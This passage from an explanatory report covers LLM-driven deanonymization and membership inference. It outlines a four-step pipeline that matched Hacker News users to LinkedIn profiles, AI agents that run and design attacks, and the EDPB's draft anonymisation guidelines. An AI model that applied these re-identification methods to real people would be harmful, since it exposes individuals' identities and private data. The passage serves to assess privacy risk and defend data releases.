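Contest results could understate the risk. The British and American red teams had two to three weeks for their attacks, and some tracks in other contests attracted fewer than 20 entries. Most contests also used data on soybeans or simulated people, so attackers had nothing useful to look up online.

Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, show how much outside data can matter. They tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles with the same people's accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum, among about 89,000 active users. They knew the correct answers because these users had linked the two accounts themselves. A language model first removed the links, names and other direct identifiers from the forum profiles. The attack then had four steps:

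1. A language model summarises what each person has revealed, such as jobs, schools and interests.
2. Another model converts the summaries into lists of numbers, and the program finds the 100 forum users most similar to each LinkedIn profile.
3. A language model compares these candidates in detail and chooses one or none.
4. The model states how confident it is, and the attacker keeps only the most confident matches.

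For comparison, Lermen and colleagues adapted the 2008 Netflix attack to professional details. In this table, recall is the share of people the attack matched correctly.

| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted Netflix attack | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Language models, first two steps | 26% | 4% |
| Language models, all four steps | 54% | 45% |

With only 1,000 candidates, the full attack had 68% recall at 90% precision. In a separate test, an agent with web access identified 226 of 338 Hacker News users, also at 90% precision, for $1 to $4 per profile. In Schneier's 1998 example, an hour of expert labour cost $125, which would pay for at least 31 such searches.

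Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that people who link their accounts publicly are probably easier to find than those who try to hide. The older method was also at a disadvantage because it was designed for tables. When both methods used film ratings taken from Reddit comments, the new one matched only 8.5% of users at 90% precision, but the older one still did worse. The new method worked much better on people who had written more. Its success rate rose from 3% for users with one film in common between their two profiles to 48% for those with ten or more.

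Low base rates are a problem for these attacks too. Lermen and colleagues estimate that a simpler version of their attack would keep a recall of about 9% at 90% precision even if only one profile in 10,000 had a match. That would require it to wrongly match at most about one in a million of the profiles without a match. They tested only 5,000 such profiles, far too few to establish such a low error rate, so the estimate is very uncertain.

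The study attacked ordinary text with the identifiers removed, not a model trained with DP, so it does not show that a contest's winning defences would fail. Its results are most relevant to organisations that publish interviews, medical notes or other free text. Anthropic, for example, released 1,250 partly redacted interviews about AI on 4 December 2025, including 125 with scientists. By January, Li (2026) had used widely available agents to link six of 24 scientist interviews to specific published works, as reported in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*. Lermen and colleagues later identified nine of 33 scientists, although they could not fully verify the matches. A contest that tested only for membership would have missed this risk.

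### AI agents that run and design attacks

AI agents could also reduce the cost of the attacks used in contests. In *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, Eniolade (2026) asked three AI models to audit classifiers for breast cancer and for deaths in intensive care. Each agent received a classifier, the patient data and written instructions, and had to program four tests, including a membership attack with four shadow models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 each completed all 18 runs correctly, and the older GPT-4o completed 11 of 18. The 54 runs cost about $47 in total.

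The instructions described each attack step by step, so the experiment tested whether agents could carry out an audit, not whether they could invent an attack. A cheap audit can also repeat the faults of its instructions. Eniolade's scheme calculates resistance to membership inference from the attack's average accuracy:

resistance = 1 − 2 · (accuracy − 0.5)

A score of 1 means that the attack did no better than guessing, and all six classifiers scored at least 0.96. But the "cautious attack" described earlier had an average accuracy of only 54.5%, even though it was right about 91% of the people it flagged. The scheme would give a model with that leak a score of 0.91, so an agent could follow such instructions perfectly and still miss the people at risk.

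Tran, Kotevska and Xiong (2026), in *Automated Membership Inference Attacks (AutoMIA)*, let agents design the attacks as well. One agent proposes ideas and checks them against earlier attempts, and another modifies the most successful designs. Other agents write the code, run it and record the results for the next attempt. The system tried up to 100 designs for each target, and Tran and colleagues then tested the best one on separate data to avoid selection bias.

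The new attacks outperformed the best human-designed attack in all six comparisons on language models that reveal only the text they generate. For one model tested on computer code, the TPR at an FPR of 1% rose from 2.2% to 13.4%. If one candidate in ten is a member, that raises the precision from about 20% to 60%. For scientific papers, the TPR at the same FPR rose only from 6% to 8%, although the attack improved much more at ranking members above non-members overall. A separate system with the same name, *AutoMIA* (2026), also has agents generate attack strategies and refine them using feedback.

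### What an old "not broken" verdict is worth

A failed attack becomes weaker evidence that a defence works as better attacks become easier to develop. In NIST's exercise, the first attacks on the dogs' genomes recovered little, but Claude and MITRE then found a better method for the same data. If an agent can try 100 attack designs, a determined attacker today might succeed where a red team with two or three weeks in 2023 failed.

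A correct DP proof with a small ε also guarantees protection against future attacks. But a system with an ε of 500 relies on tests to show that it protects data in practice, and those tests can become outdated. Agents might also find programming errors that human reviewers missed.

Defenders can use the same tools to retest their systems whenever attacks improve. If they find a leak in a running service, they can repair it or switch the service off. But they have to test data before publishing it, as Lermen and colleagues recommend.

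Automated testing also makes selection bias a bigger problem. Suppose an agent tries 100 useless attacks, each with a 5% chance of appearing to work. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one appears to work is over 99%.

### The attacker in Europe's draft guidelines

European organisations have to judge such risks when they decide whether their data is anonymous. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*, adopted for consultation in July 2026, require the likelihood of identifying someone to be insignificant in practice, but not necessarily zero.

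The organisation must consider everyone who may receive the data directly or indirectly, including people who obtain it illegally. These may include rogue employees, neighbours, investigative journalists, intelligence agencies and criminals. The EDPB warns against assuming that an attacker would lack motivation, because motives are hard to assess and can change. An unskilled recipient may still be a threat if they could easily hire an expert. The organisation may generally assume that people will obey the law, unless there is evidence of a concrete risk that they won't. However, a contract that forbids re-identification does not count as a legal prohibition.

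The draft has three criteria: no record should be unique, nobody should be able to link the data to other data about the same person, and nobody should be able to infer anything specific and meaningful about an individual from it. Membership inference falls under the third. In the EDPB's example, someone works out from a supposedly anonymous dataset that Alex belongs to a rowing club. An organisation can test whether an inference depends on a person's data by producing the release with and without that person's record and checking whether the inference works in both cases. Differential privacy is defined by the same comparison.

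The draft gives some support to both sides of the argument about base rates. An attack can succeed even if it works against only one person in a large dataset, and the dataset counts as anonymous only if the risk is insignificant for everyone in it. But the attacker also needs enough confidence to act on the result. In another of the EDPB's examples, an attack correctly infers one employee's salary but does not count as effective because the attacker cannot tell which employee that is. By this reasoning, a list of names with a precision of 2.5% would probably not count as identification, whereas an attack that reliably exposed one member in a thousand would. The draft sets no minimum precision comparable to the 95% that Jebreel and colleagues require.

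Organisations may begin with a simplified assessment that ignores differences between attackers and asks whether anybody could identify people in the data. If the data passes, the organisation can treat it as anonymous. If it fails, the organisation can still examine whether any realistic recipient would have the necessary access and knowledge. A contest that gives its attackers generous access works in a similar way, but a pass is less conclusive because the attackers may have missed the best method.

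The EDPB expects AI agents to further reduce the time and cost of re-identification, and recommends that assessments include safety margins. Organisations that judged a dataset anonymous under the 2014 guidance do not have to reassess it, although the EDPB considers regular reassessment good practice. If the re-identification risk is no longer insignificant, the data counts as personal again, and the organisation becomes accountable for any processing of it.
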